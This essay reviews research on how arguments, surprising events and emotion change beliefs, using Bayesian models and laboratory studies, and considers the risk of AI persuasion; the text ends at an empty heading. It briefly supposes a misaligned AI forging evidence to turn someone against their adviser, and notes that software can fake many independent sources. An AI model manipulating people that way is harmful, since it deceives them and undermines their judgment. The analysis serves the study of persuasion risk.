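# Arguments, surprising events and belief change, and what they imply for the risk of AI persuasion

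## The question, and how a change of mind is measured

Persuasion is a deliberate, successful attempt to influence what other people think by communicating with them, when they have some freedom to refuse. Druckman (2021), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, takes this definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe and traces the study of persuasion back to Aristotle. The subject has new practical importance because large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write arguments on any topic, answer objections and talk with millions of people at once.

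How much harm persuasive AI could do depends on what changes people's minds. Some people think that arguments rarely do, and that people make large changes of outlook only after something surprising and emotionally powerful happens. They conclude that an AI that can only write has limited power over opinion, and that an AI that fakes events or secretly arranges them is the greater danger.

Sarah Stein Lubrano, a researcher who works between psychology and politics, gives the strong version of this reasoning's starting point in her Guardian opinion piece *This article won’t change your mind. Here’s why* (2025), where she writes that "arguments alone have no meaningful effect on people’s beliefs". Part of her evidence is an analysis of 56 televised debates in 22 elections, covering nearly 100,000 respondents, in which researchers found no sign that debates helped voters make up or change their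 minds. She also cites polling in which the share of Republican voters who thought felons should be able to be president rose from 17% before Donald Trump's criminal conviction in 2024 to 58% directly afterwards. Stein Lubrano attributes the rise to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their own beliefs or actions conflict. In her account, friendships and first-hand experience cause most of the belief change that people credit to words.

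Neither example fits the strong claim well. In a debate, two skilled speakers argue against each other and their effects may cancel, so a net change of zero is a poor measure of how far one side would move people if unopposed. The conviction was an event, and opinion did move by 41 percentage points. But these voters gave up a rule about felons and kept supporting Trump. People who face a dramatic event can still choose, to some extent, which of their views to revise.

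The older, more hopeful view is chiefly that of John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "wrong opinions and practices gradually yield to fact and argument". Mill did not think experience could correct opinions by itself, since people need discussion to work out what an experience means. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *Can arguments change minds?*, finds Mill too optimistic about how people behave, since they ignore unwelcome arguments, explain them away or dismiss the person making them. For an argument to work, she says, the listener has to encounter it, regard its source as worth hearing and engage with its content. Even then the listener may not be persuaded. She concludes that arguments do sometimes change minds, including on matters central to a person's life, when trust is already in place. That puts her closer to Stein Lubrano than their headline positions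 suggest, since much of the difference between those positions depends on the word "alone".

### Three claims and the premises between them

The reasoning about AI contains three claims that people tend to treat as one. The *surprise claim* is that large changes of mind need surprising, emotionally charged evidence. The *ceiling claim* is that persuasion by text alone, however skilled, can produce only limited change. The *staging claim* is that the main persuasion danger from AI is faked or engineered events rather than argument.

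Stein Lubrano does not quite make the surprise claim, since a friendship can change someone's views without surprising them. Howard Darmstadter's *The Limits of Argument* comes closer. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, he distinguishes peripheral beliefs, which people drop easily, from central ones, which they protect by adjusting something else. Darmstadter writes that people do change central beliefs, but often only after a personal event such as falling in love or the death of a relative, or a catastrophe such as war or plague. He offers no data for this observation. One of his examples also counts against the idea that surprise is enough to change a belief. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment announced neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues waited, and within a year the team had traced the result to flaws in its equipment.

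Even if the surprise claim is true, the ceiling claim follows only if text cannot surprise or move people. That is doubtful, because people routinely learn of deaths, wars and betrayals by reading about them. Druckman reviews experiments in which a few lines about a disease's symptoms provoked disgust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that tells someone their longtime adviser is secretly undermining them, and supplies the evidence. Such a message is a written argument and also a shock, and if the AI has forged the evidence, it is a staged event too. A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that reading about something moves people less than seeing it. That may be right, but it is a further claim about degree and needs separate evidence.

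Researchers also dispute the ceiling claim directly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. That result alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the same low ceiling might limit both the experts and the AI systems.

The staging claim depends on even more conditions. The audience has to believe the event happened and draw the conclusion the stager intended, and Trump's conviction suggests that the second step is far from automatic. The effect then has to survive the next month's news and, quite possibly, the exposure of the fake. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the think tank CSIS, treats people's own ability to recognise synthetic media as the main current defence, and warns that AI-enabled deception could erode trust in information of every kind. If people stop trusting recordings, both forgers and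 honest witnesses will find it harder to convince them.

Even if arguments work better than Stein Lubrano thinks, forged events might still do more damage, because a lie about what happened can start a riot in an afternoon.

### Belief, attitude, salience and behaviour

Published conclusions about persuasion often seem to contradict each other. Druckman quotes one author who says campaigns are clearly persuasive and others who think sizable campaign effects are very unlikely. He argues that such studies differ in the speaker, the topic, the setting, and the outcome the researchers measured. Differences in the outcome measured cause much of the confusion about surprising events.

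A *belief* is how probable a person thinks a factual claim is, for instance that a new nuclear reactor will have a serious accident in its lifetime. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, applies to beliefs in this sense. An *attitude* is how far the person favours or opposes something, such as building the reactor. *Salience* is how much attention the issue gets, whatever people think about it. After an accident abroad, voters may talk about little except reactors for a month, then go back to taxes and housing without having changed their opinions. *Behaviour* is what people do, such as signing a petition, voting for a party that promises to close the plants, or moving house.

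Beliefs and attitudes can move separately. In a model that Druckman recommends, an attitude is a weighted sum of a person's evaluations of a thing's different aspects:

Attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

Here vᵢ is the person's rating of the thing on aspect i, and wᵢ is how much that aspect counts for them. Someone might rate nuclear power +4 for its effect on the climate and −6 for the risk of accidents, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their attitude is then 2.8 − 1.8 = +1.0, mildly in favour. If an accident abroad fills the news and the weights shift to 0.4 and 0.6, the attitude becomes 1.6 − 3.6 = −2.0. The person has turned from supporter to opponent without revising either rating, and may turn back once the coverage stops. Each weight describes attention to one aspect of an issue, whereas salience, as defined above, is attention to the whole issue. A dramatic event can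 raise both the weight of one aspect and the salience of the issue.

A change in attitude may not change behaviour. In Druckman's summary, whether people act on an attitude depends on how strongly they hold it, what others around them do and expect, how easy the action seems, and what they feel. Someone who opposes the reactor may never sign the petition if their neighbours work at the plant.

Researchers also need to separate a person's view of the message from their view of the messenger. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) illustrates this with an invented family dinner at which a conservative uncle lectures a progressive relative about immigration. On a scale from 1 to 100, the relative's support for a border wall falls from 2 to 1 and their affection for the uncle falls from 90 to 8, but their support for other border security spending rises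 from 20 to 25. The relative leaves furious and would deny having been persuaded of anything, despite having moved toward the uncle's position on that spending.

### Small shifts and complete reversals

An average change doesn't show how much each person changed. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question on a 0 to 100 scale and the average rises by 5 points. Everyone may have moved by 5 points, or 50 people may have swung from 0 to 100 while the other 950 stayed where they were. Comparing group averages in an experiment is not enough to distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message.

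Coppock thinks the first pattern is the normal one, with people of all parties and backgrounds moving in the direction of the information they receive, by similar and usually small amounts. The surprise claim is mainly about the second pattern, especially *conversion*, the lasting replacement of one political or religious outlook by another. So studies showing small average effects from arguments, however many there are, neither establish nor refute the surprise claim.

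Percentages of supporters need similar care. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured views on a five-point scale and also recoded the answers so that any degree of support counted as 1 and anything else as 0. Under that coding, a person who moves from indifference to mild support counts as a new supporter, but a move from strong to mild opposition does not register.

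### Putting effects on one scale

The simplest measure is how many points the average moved. To compare scales of different lengths, one can convert each to a scale from 0 to 100. For example, a shift of 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, which spans four units, is about 9 points out of 100.

The same shift in points can be larger or smaller relative to the existing disagreement, depending on the study. To account for this, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The result is called Cohen's *d*. If answers about nuclear power have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift gives a *d* of 0.20. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a 5-point gain in support gives a *d* of 0.10.

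Textbooks often call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, considers these labels arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably cut suicide rates with a *d* of 0.1 would matter a great deal. He suggests a more intuitive way to interpret *d*, as the chance that a randomly chosen person who received the message scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. That chance is 50% if the message has no effect, and about 56% if *d* is 0.20 and answers follow a bell curve.

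Studies of real events often report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things vary together, such as living near a disaster and worrying about its cause. The usual conversion is

d = 2r/√(1 − r²).

For r = 0.10 this gives 0.20/√0.99, or about 0.20. The shortcut is exact when the two groups are equal in size. *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* (Metsämuuronen, 2026) shows that it can be badly wrong when they are not. The full formula for two groups replaces the 2 with 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people in one group. If only 5% of a sample lived through the event, an r of 0.10 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.46, more than double the shortcut's result. Converting a correlation to *d* does not show that the event caused the difference.

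### Persistence and reach

*Persistence* is the share of an initial shift still present at a later measurement. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot moved support for immigrants' access to college aid by 0.363 scale points straight after the conversation. Five weeks later, 0.206 points of that shift remained, a persistence of 57%. A campaigner cares about the later figure. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman warn campaigns that voters have often forgotten early persuasion by Election Day. Someone staging an event to provoke an immediate panic might need the shift to last only a few hours.

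Even a strong and lasting effect does little if hardly anyone receives the message. As a rough rule,

effect on the population ≈ effect on those reached × reach,

where *reach* is the share of the population that receives and attends to the message or event. A conversation that moves people by 5 points but reaches 1% of adults shifts the national average by 0.05 points. A forged video that moves its viewers by only half a point but reaches 60% of adults shifts it by 0.3. Give the conversation the video's audience and it shifts the average by 3 points. Any comparison between argument and staged events therefore depends on who is listening as much as on what persuades them. The rule is rough because it leaves out people who hear about the message second-hand.

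Chen and colleagues use the same logic to estimate what a month of unskippable YouTube advertising could do. They start from a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in their survey experiment and assume that the effect in ordinary life is 1% as large, the lowest figure any of the 12 experts they consulted gave. That leaves 0.05 points, or 21,000 votes across 42 million viewers. The median expert's figure of 14% would have given 294,000 votes, so the assumption about how much of the effect carries over to ordinary life can change the estimate more than anything measured in the experiment.

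Economists also use the change in a whole population to estimate the effect on the people who could have been moved. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, do this with the *persuasion rate*, which divides the observed change in behaviour by the extra share of people who received the message, then by the share not already doing what the message asked. In their example, mailed reminders raise turnout by only 1 percentage point, but if 10% of the target group received a reminder and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

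### What each kind of study can show

In laboratory experiments, researchers control what participants expect and what they then learn, so they can measure surprise directly, though often on questions people care little about. Survey experiments deal with real political issues. Researchers randomly assign recruited participants to a message or a conversation and then ask for their views, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the message. But the participants have agreed to take part and are told to pay attention, so these experiments don't measure how many people would see the message or pay attention to it in ordinary life.

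Field experiments also use random assignment, but without an artificial audience. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe trials in which researchers sent canvassers to randomly chosen households and then checked public records to see who had voted. Researchers can't randomly assign a war or a reactor accident, so they look for natural experiments, in which an unplanned event separates people into exposed and unexposed groups. The comparison is sound only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event. The surprise claim is especially hard to test this way because a real disaster brings weeks of commentary, so a natural experiment measures the combined effect of the shock and the arguments about it.

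Complete reversals of belief are too rare for most experiments to catch. The evidence on them comes from surveys that follow the same people for years and from life histories. The surveys can show when a person's view changed but can seldom isolate the cause. In life histories, people name the cause themselves, but Dutilh Novaes cautions against taking their accounts at face value, because people rationalise and often cannot tell what changed their minds.

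## What theory says about surprise, evidence and argument

Probability theory specifies exactly how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. People don't follow it exactly, and it doesn't cover attitudes or salience. But the surprise claim and the ceiling claim both rest on assumptions about what evidence and argument can do, and we can check some of those assumptions with theory alone.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

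Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. After new evidence,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman who lives by a river thinks there is a 5% chance that the chemical plant upstream is leaking. Then she finds hundreds of dead fish on the bank. She estimates that the chance of this happening in a given year is 80% if the plant is leaking and 4% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds she gives a leak rise from 1/19 to 20/19, which is a probability of about 51%.

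Suppose that instead of a dramatic event, she comes across ten minor signs over several months, such as an odd smell or a poor reading from a neighbour's test kit. Each had a 54% chance of turning up if the plant is leaking and a 40% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.35. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply, and 1.35¹⁰ is about 20. Her belief again rises to about 51%.

The result depends heavily on the ten signs being independent. If they are remarks by ten neighbours all repeating one man's story, the first has a ratio of 1.35, but the other nine have a ratio of 1, because the neighbours will pass the story on whether or not it is true. Her belief should then rise only to 6.6%, or to about 11% if the remarks go back to three separate stories. If she mistakes them for ten independent signs, it will rise to 51%. A persuader with one weak piece of evidence can therefore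 gain a lot by making it appear to come from many sources, and software that rewrites one account in ten different voices makes this easy.

### Rare events and informative events

*Surprisal* measures how improbable an observation was beforehand. It is the negative logarithm of the probability, usually in base 2, so the result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. Suppose lightning destroys the sign outside the plant, and the chance of that was 0.001 whether or not the plant was leaking. The surprisal is about 10 bits, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the woman's belief about the leak stays at 5%.

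Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed a different measure, on which an observation is surprising only if it changes what the observer believes. *Bayesian surprise* is the divergence between the beliefs a person holds after the observation and those they held before:

Bayesian surprise = Σ new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. For the dead fish, the two hypotheses are that the plant is leaking and that it isn't, and the calculation is

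0.513 × log₂(0.513/0.05) + 0.487 × log₂(0.487/0.95) ≈ 1.72 − 0.47 = 1.25 bits.

The lightning scores zero. The woman gave the fish a 7.8% chance of appearing, so their surprisal was only 3.7 bits, but they changed her belief a lot. If she had thought such a sight much rarer, with probabilities of 2% and 0.1% instead of 80% and 4%, its surprisal would have been 9 bits and her belief would have changed by the same amount.

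Even an event that everyone expected can be informative. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, an online tutorial, describes two cavemen with rival theories about what a rock does when released. One predicts with 95% confidence that it will fall, while the other gives falling only a 33% chance. When the rock falls, the likelihood ratio is about 3 in favour of the bolder theory, and an onlooker who gave that theory a 50% chance should now give it about 74%.

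Researchers use "surprise" for many different quantities. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions and proves that surprisal alone does not determine Bayesian surprise. In its example, someone opens the curtains and sees fresh snow after a forecast of sunshine. The person may be surprised because the prediction was wrong, or because they now have to trust the forecast less.

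The claim that large changes of belief need surprise is true by definition if "surprising" means high in Bayesian surprise, because Bayesian surprise is the size of the change. If it means high in surprisal, the claim is not true by definition, but it is partly right. A single observation that raises a belief from p to q can have had a probability of at most p/q beforehand, because someone who fully expected to see convincing evidence would be convinced already. For a rise from 5% to 51%, the limit is just under 10%, or about 3.4 bits, which is a little less likely than three heads in a row. The essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* explains that a person should expect as much downward as upward movement, on average, from each observation. In the example, a year without dead fish should lower the woman's belief from 5% to about 1%.

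So a large, sudden change of belief needs something fairly unexpected, though not necessarily shocking. Gradual change needs less. Each of the ten minor signs had a surprisal of about 1.3 bits or less, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

### How an argument can work without new observations

An ideal Bayesian has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, so an argument built only from facts they already have cannot change their beliefs. Real people have not worked out all these implications. The woman by the river may know that the plant changed its solvent in March and, from a different conversation, that anglers stopped catching trout in April, without ever having connected the two. Someone who points out the dates can change her mind without giving her any new observation.

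In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) turns this idea into a mathematical problem. A speaker has a set of facts and wants to raise a listener's belief in some claim to at least a chosen level. The problem is to determine whether any selection of the facts will do it. Checking a proposed selection takes a single calculation of a conditional probability, but finding one that works can be very slow. Each extra fact doubles the number of possible selections, which exceeds a trillion with 40 facts.

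The speaker can't just rank the facts by persuasiveness and report the top ones, because each fact can change the significance of the others. Wojtowicz proves that finding a persuasive message is *NP-complete*. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody has a method that always finds them quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. He proves this by taking another NP-complete problem, choosing sets that together cover every item exactly once, and rewriting it as a persuasion problem. Any fast general method for finding persuasive messages would then solve that problem quickly too. He compares persuasion to mathematical proof, which is also easier to check than to discover.

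This asymmetry helps explain why people can be persuaded even when all the relevant facts are public. It also gives a reason to doubt the ceiling claim. If good arguments are hard to find and easy to accept, the best arguments anyone has heard on a subject may be much weaker than the best that exist, and a more skilled searcher, human or AI, could find better ones.

The theorem does not establish how much better the arguments could get. It concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, for instance when each fact is a separate measurement and the speaker can report the highest ones. The difficulty also applies to machines. A computer a thousand times faster that tried every selection could handle only about ten more facts in the same time. The theorem also sets no minimum for how persuasive the best argument must be, and if the facts point strongly the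 other way, there may be no selection that convinces anyone. The listener in the model also takes the reported facts at face value and doesn't consider what the speaker left out.

### Why strong evidence can fail

A listener who does ask will often find that the evidence is much weaker than it looked. In the earlier example, each of the ten minor signs had a 40% chance of turning up even if the plant was clean. A campaigner who checks 25 possible signs can therefore expect about ten positives even at a clean plant. If the campaigner reports any ten positives and leaves out the rest of the results, the likelihood ratio of the report is about 1.6 rather than 20, and the woman's belief should rise from 5% to only about 8%.

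Evidence can also fail to change a belief because people blame something else for the conflict. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, analyses *auxiliary hypotheses*, the supporting assumptions that connect a belief to the evidence, such as the assumption that a telescope works or that a witness is honest. An observation that seems to contradict a belief actually contradicts the combination of the belief and its auxiliary hypotheses, so any of them could be wrong.

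Changing the auxiliary hypothesis is sometimes the right response. In the 1840s the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and observers then found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

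Gershman takes a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for how much of the blame the central belief should absorb. If h is the central belief, a the auxiliary hypothesis and d an observation that rules out their both being true, then

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

Here P(h) is the probability of h before the observation, P(h | d) is its probability afterwards, and P(a | h) is the probability of the auxiliary hypothesis if h is true. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that a senator is honest, and a newspaper reports that the senator took bribes. If the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the newspaper is reliable, their belief in the senator's honesty should fall only to 82%. If they think the chance is 90%, it should fall to 47%. The voter with 50% trust in the newspaper should lose much more faith in it than in the senator. Their trust in it should fall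 from 50% to 9% if they had thought its reliability was independent of the senator's honesty.

The newspaper's report has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − t) against the senator, where t is the voter's trust in the newspaper. The ratio is 2 when trust is 50% and 10 when it is 90%. A ratio of 20, the same as for the dead fish, would take 95% trust. These figures assume that an unreliable newspaper was certain to run the story. A detailed report that even a bad newspaper would be unlikely to invent is stronger evidence. The same reasoning applies to any event that people know about only through reports or recordings, and the possibility of forgery reduces t.

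A campaigner can therefore defend a belief by attacking the sources of the evidence against it, without answering any of that evidence. Gershman's examples include the tobacco industry's campaign against research on smoking and the Trump administration's use of the label "fake news". He concludes that a persuader often has to change the auxiliary hypotheses before the evidence can have much effect. He regards it as unresolved whether people actually reason this way. Motivated reasoning, in which people reject evidence because they dislike it, could explain many of the same observations.

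People with different background assumptions can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Gershman describes an explanation by Jern and colleagues in which neither group is irrational. A reader who suspects researchers of distorting their results may take an unwelcome study as further evidence of bias, and so become surer of the opposite conclusion.

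*Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia) applies this idea to the Senate hearing of September 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony about her allegation of sexual assault. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe. Days after it, 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The earlier figures aren't broken down by party, so they don't show how far apart the parties already were, or whether anyone moved against the testimony. But a dramatic and emotional event that millions of people watched clearly did not bring the two sides together.

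In the simplest model that Freeborn and colleagues use, people judge a claim by way of an intermediate question, such as whether a witness is reliable. If two people agree on how the claim depends on the witness's reliability, then

gap in belief about the claim = δ × gap in belief about reliability,

where δ is the probability of the claim if the witness is reliable minus its probability if the witness is not. Say these probabilities are 90% and 30%, so that δ is 0.6. Two people who, after the testimony, put the witness's reliability at 80% and 20% will then differ by 36 percentage points about the claim. Anything that brings them together on reliability will bring them together on the claim. In this model the testimony moves both people in the same direction, if by different amounts. Movement in opposite directions takes a more complicated network of background beliefs, and for that Freeborn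 and colleagues rely on the work of Jern and colleagues.

They also looked at 3,051 discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and credit replies that change it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to succeed. Replies that challenged the poster's assumptions were less likely to succeed, and replies that a language model had labelled as using logic and evidence were slightly less likely to. This fits the theory that persuaders do better when they establish common ground first, but the support is weak. The analysis did not control for topic or reply length, and people may concede points more often in discussions that are already going well.

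### Surprise and the speed of learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists often describe learning with a simpler rule than Bayes':

change in belief = learning rate × prediction error.

The *prediction error* is the gap between what a person expected and what they then learned, and the *learning rate* is the fraction of that gap by which they revise their expectation. Suppose you expect a friend at a café at 6:00 and she arrives at 5:40. With a learning rate of 0.1, you will expect her at 5:58 tomorrow. A low rate works well while her journey stays the same, because it averages out daily variation, but it adjusts too slowly if a new bridge has permanently shortened her trip. After five days of arrivals at 5:40, you would still expect her at about 5:52.

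A good learner would therefore raise the learning rate when the world seems to have changed. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, from whom the bridge example comes, show that exact Bayesian reasoning does this automatically in a world with occasional abrupt changes. The new belief is a weighted average of two others. One adds the latest observation to everything learned so far, and the other discards past experience and starts again from the latest observation. The weight on starting again is

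γ = mS/(1 + mS), with m = c/(1 − c).

Here c is the chance of a change at any given moment. S is the probability of the observation given no past experience, divided by its probability given current beliefs. If c is 5% and S is 20, then γ is about 51%. γ is the probability that a change has just happened, calculated by Bayes' rule, so the arithmetic is the same as for the dead fish. Because S is a likelihood ratio, an observation that is equally improbable with and without a change gives the learner no extra reason to start again.

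To connect this with the simpler rule, *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses the formula

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ,

where Ω is the probability that a change has just happened and τ is a measure of how uncertain the learner was already. Take τ as 0.1. If your friend's arrival times usually vary by half an hour, 5:40 is no sign of a change, Ω stays near 5%, and the learning rate is about 0.15. If she is normally punctual to the minute and Ω rises to 51%, the rate is about 0.56, and you will expect her at 5:49 tomorrow. The prediction error was 20 minutes in both cases.

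Surprise can also be a reason to learn less. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, compare a setting where surprising outcomes signal a lasting change with one where they are flukes. Their model raises the learning rate after a surprise in the first setting and lowers it in the second, and their participants broadly did the same. Political events are rarely easy to classify this way. A reactor accident might show that reactors in general are more dangerous than people thought, or only that one operator was careless. Much of the public argument after a disaster is about which interpretation is right, so the event's effect depends partly on who wins that argument.

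The best theoretical case for the surprise claim comes from economics. In the model in Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), people follow Bayes' rule as long as the news is not too improbable. If their current theory gave the news a probability at or below some threshold, they return to all the theories they had considered, update how plausible each one is, and adopt the most plausible. For example, an investor with a threshold of 1% might give 90% to the theory that markets are stable, under which a crash this year has a probability of 0.5%, and 10% to the theory that they are fragile, under which it has a probability of 10%. She acts as if the first theory were certain. After a crash, the fragile theory has a probability of about 69%, so she switches to it completely.

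An improbable event triggers this sudden change of outlook, but the event still has to favour one theory over another. If both theories had given the crash a probability of 0.5%, the investor would have gone back to her list, found the stable theory still at 90%, and kept it. A persuader may not need to change a listener's outlook at all. *Persuasion: The Art of Changing Worldviews* (Galperti, 2019) identifies conditions under which a persuader does better by hiding the evidence that contradicts a listener's worldview and exploiting that worldview instead.

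### What theory predicts about emotion

In all these models, how much evidence changes a belief depends on how well it distinguishes the claim from the alternatives, given what the listener already assumes. None of the models has a term for emotion. If an upsetting photograph and a table of figures had the same likelihood ratio, a Bayesian would change their belief by the same amount after seeing either.

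Emotion might still matter for reasons outside the models. Striking things get noticed, and people can't learn from evidence they ignore. When Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips, 72% of their gaze shifts went to parts of the picture that were more surprising than average, though the measure of surprise covered only features such as colour and movement. Bodily arousal may also be part of how the brain registers that something has changed. Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, found that wider pupils went with more learning after lasting changes but less after one-off oddities, suggesting that arousal doesn't simply increase learning. To test whether emotion adds to the force of evidence, an experimenter has to vary the emotion while keeping the information the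 same.

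## Laboratory experiments on surprise and emotion

Surprise is easier than emotion to vary without changing the information people receive. An experimenter can give everyone the same written fact but ask only some of them to guess it first. Those who guess then find out exactly how wrong they were.

### Guessing before learning

*The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* (Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman, 2021) used this design to study political beliefs, first with 704 people online and then with another 1,073 matched to the US census. Participants rated how strongly they believed 36 statements, some neutral and some associated with Democrats or Republicans. A randomly chosen group then guessed statistics related to the statements before seeing the true figures, while the rest saw the figures without guessing. Everyone then rated the statements again.

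*Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction errors helps to change false beliefs* (Dolan, 2021) gives an example from Vlasceanu. To change someone's belief that the US justice system is fair to racial minorities, a persuader would first ask how many times more likely a Black American is than a white American to go to prison for a similar crime. The persuader would then give the answer, which Vlasceanu puts at five. A person who guessed two should revise the belief more than a person who guessed four.

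Belief change rose linearly with the size of the error, as the learning rule in the previous section predicts if the learning rate is constant. This held for both parties and every type of statement.

But the researchers randomized only who guessed, not how accurate the guesses were. Someone who guessed two was probably already more convinced that the system was fair, and so had more room to change their belief. The safe comparison is between everyone who guessed and everyone who did not. Dolan reports that guessers updated their beliefs more, but Vlasceanu and colleagues, in their own summary, claim an advantage only for those who made large errors.

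Guessing may help because it prevents hindsight bias, the feeling of having known something all along. *Learning From Surprise* describes surprise as a signal of how well a person can explain new information, and says hindsight bias can interfere with that signal. It suggests considering other possible answers before seeing the real one. A chatbot can prompt people to do this more easily than a leaflet can, because it can ask the question and wait for a reply.

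### Surprising statistics

The psychologist Michael Ranney has long studied how a single number can change someone's view of an issue. In *Surprise, Surprise* (2007), Munnich, Ranney and Song asked 95 American eighth-graders to estimate eight statistics each, such as the share of US residents in prison. The pupils then saw the true figures, rated their surprise from 1 to 5, and tried to recall half the figures about eight days later and the other half after 12 weeks.

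The more a figure had surprised pupils, the more their answers improved between the first guess and the later test (p = 0.02), and the length of the delay made no reliable difference. Legal immigration, at 3 per 1,000 residents, was the most surprising figure, and pupils' recall of it was on average about 19 times more accurate than their guesses. The link between surprise and improvement remained when the researchers left this figure out. For ten of the twelve figures with average surprise ratings below 3, the later answers were worse than the first guesses, apparently because pupils had forgotten the figures and were guessing again with less effort.

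The researchers measured improvement by dividing the first error by the later one, which explains part of this result. A pupil whose guess was ten times too high could improve tenfold, while one who was nearly right could barely improve. Large first errors also cause surprise, so surprise and measured improvement would be somewhat correlated even if surprise did nothing for memory.

In earlier work that Munnich and colleagues describe, Ranney's group also asked participants what they would like the number of abortions in the US to be, before and after telling them the true number. When the question compared abortions with births, people's guesses were far off and their preferences often changed out of proportion. Someone who had wanted half the number they guessed might now want a tenth of the true number. When the question compared abortions with the number of fertile women, the guesses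 were closer, and people mostly wanted the same fraction as before. Both questions were about the same number of abortions, but the comparison with births surprised people and changed what they favoured.

All of these surprises came from written numbers, so the ceiling claim can't depend on text being unable to surprise people. But a startling statistic about prisons is a much milder shock than a riot.

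### Confident mistakes

Being wrong should surprise people most when they felt sure. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people were also most likely to correct the mistakes they had felt sure about, which is called the *hypercorrection effect*. People answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and saw the correct answer whenever they were wrong. On a later test they corrected 61% of their low-confidence mistakes, 81% of medium-confidence ones and 87% of high-confidence ones. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, since confidence usually means that an answer is strong in memory and so might be harder to correct. If each answer counts as one yes-or-no result, the gap between 61% and 87% is about 0.6 standard deviations, though the figures come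 from only 23 people who had made mistakes at all three levels.

People often still remembered their original wrong answers. The later test asked them to give three possible answers and star the correct one. They listed their old mistake more often if they had been confident of it (77% against 51%), but they usually starred the right answer.

Some of the effect is unrelated to surprise, because people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, where the correct answer may already be partly familiar. When Butterfield and Metcalfe adjusted for question difficulty, the average correlation between confidence and correction was only 0.11, or a *d* of roughly 0.2.

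To test whether attention explains the rest, they had 39 students listen for tones while the correct answers appeared on a screen. Students missed more tones when the answer corrected a confident mistake, and later did better on questions where they had missed the tone. This suggests that the surprising answers had taken their attention. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) replicated the basic finding and showed that neither trick questions nor immediate feedback caused it.

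### Anxiety and the search for information

According to affective intelligence theory, developed by the political scientists George Marcus, W. Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen, people rely on habit in politics while events go as expected, and enthusiasm reinforces that habit. When something clashes with their expectations, they become anxious. Anxiety makes them stop relying on habit, pay attention and look for information, but it doesn't determine what they conclude. If the theory is right, arguments are more likely than usual to persuade people during a shock, which makes it hard to treat events and arguments as competing explanations of belief change.

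The original evidence came from surveys of American voters, in which anxious people paid more attention to campaigns and learned more from them. But surveys can't rule out that following a campaign closely makes people anxious. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010), in *The Affective Tipping Point*, review experiments that used political adverts to provoke emotion, and the results are mixed. In one by R. A. Holbrook, highly anxious people responded more to new information but remembered it less accurately. In another, by Ted Brader, anxious viewers remembered more about the issue in the advert but did not look for more information, which is the step most important to the theory.

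### The affective tipping point

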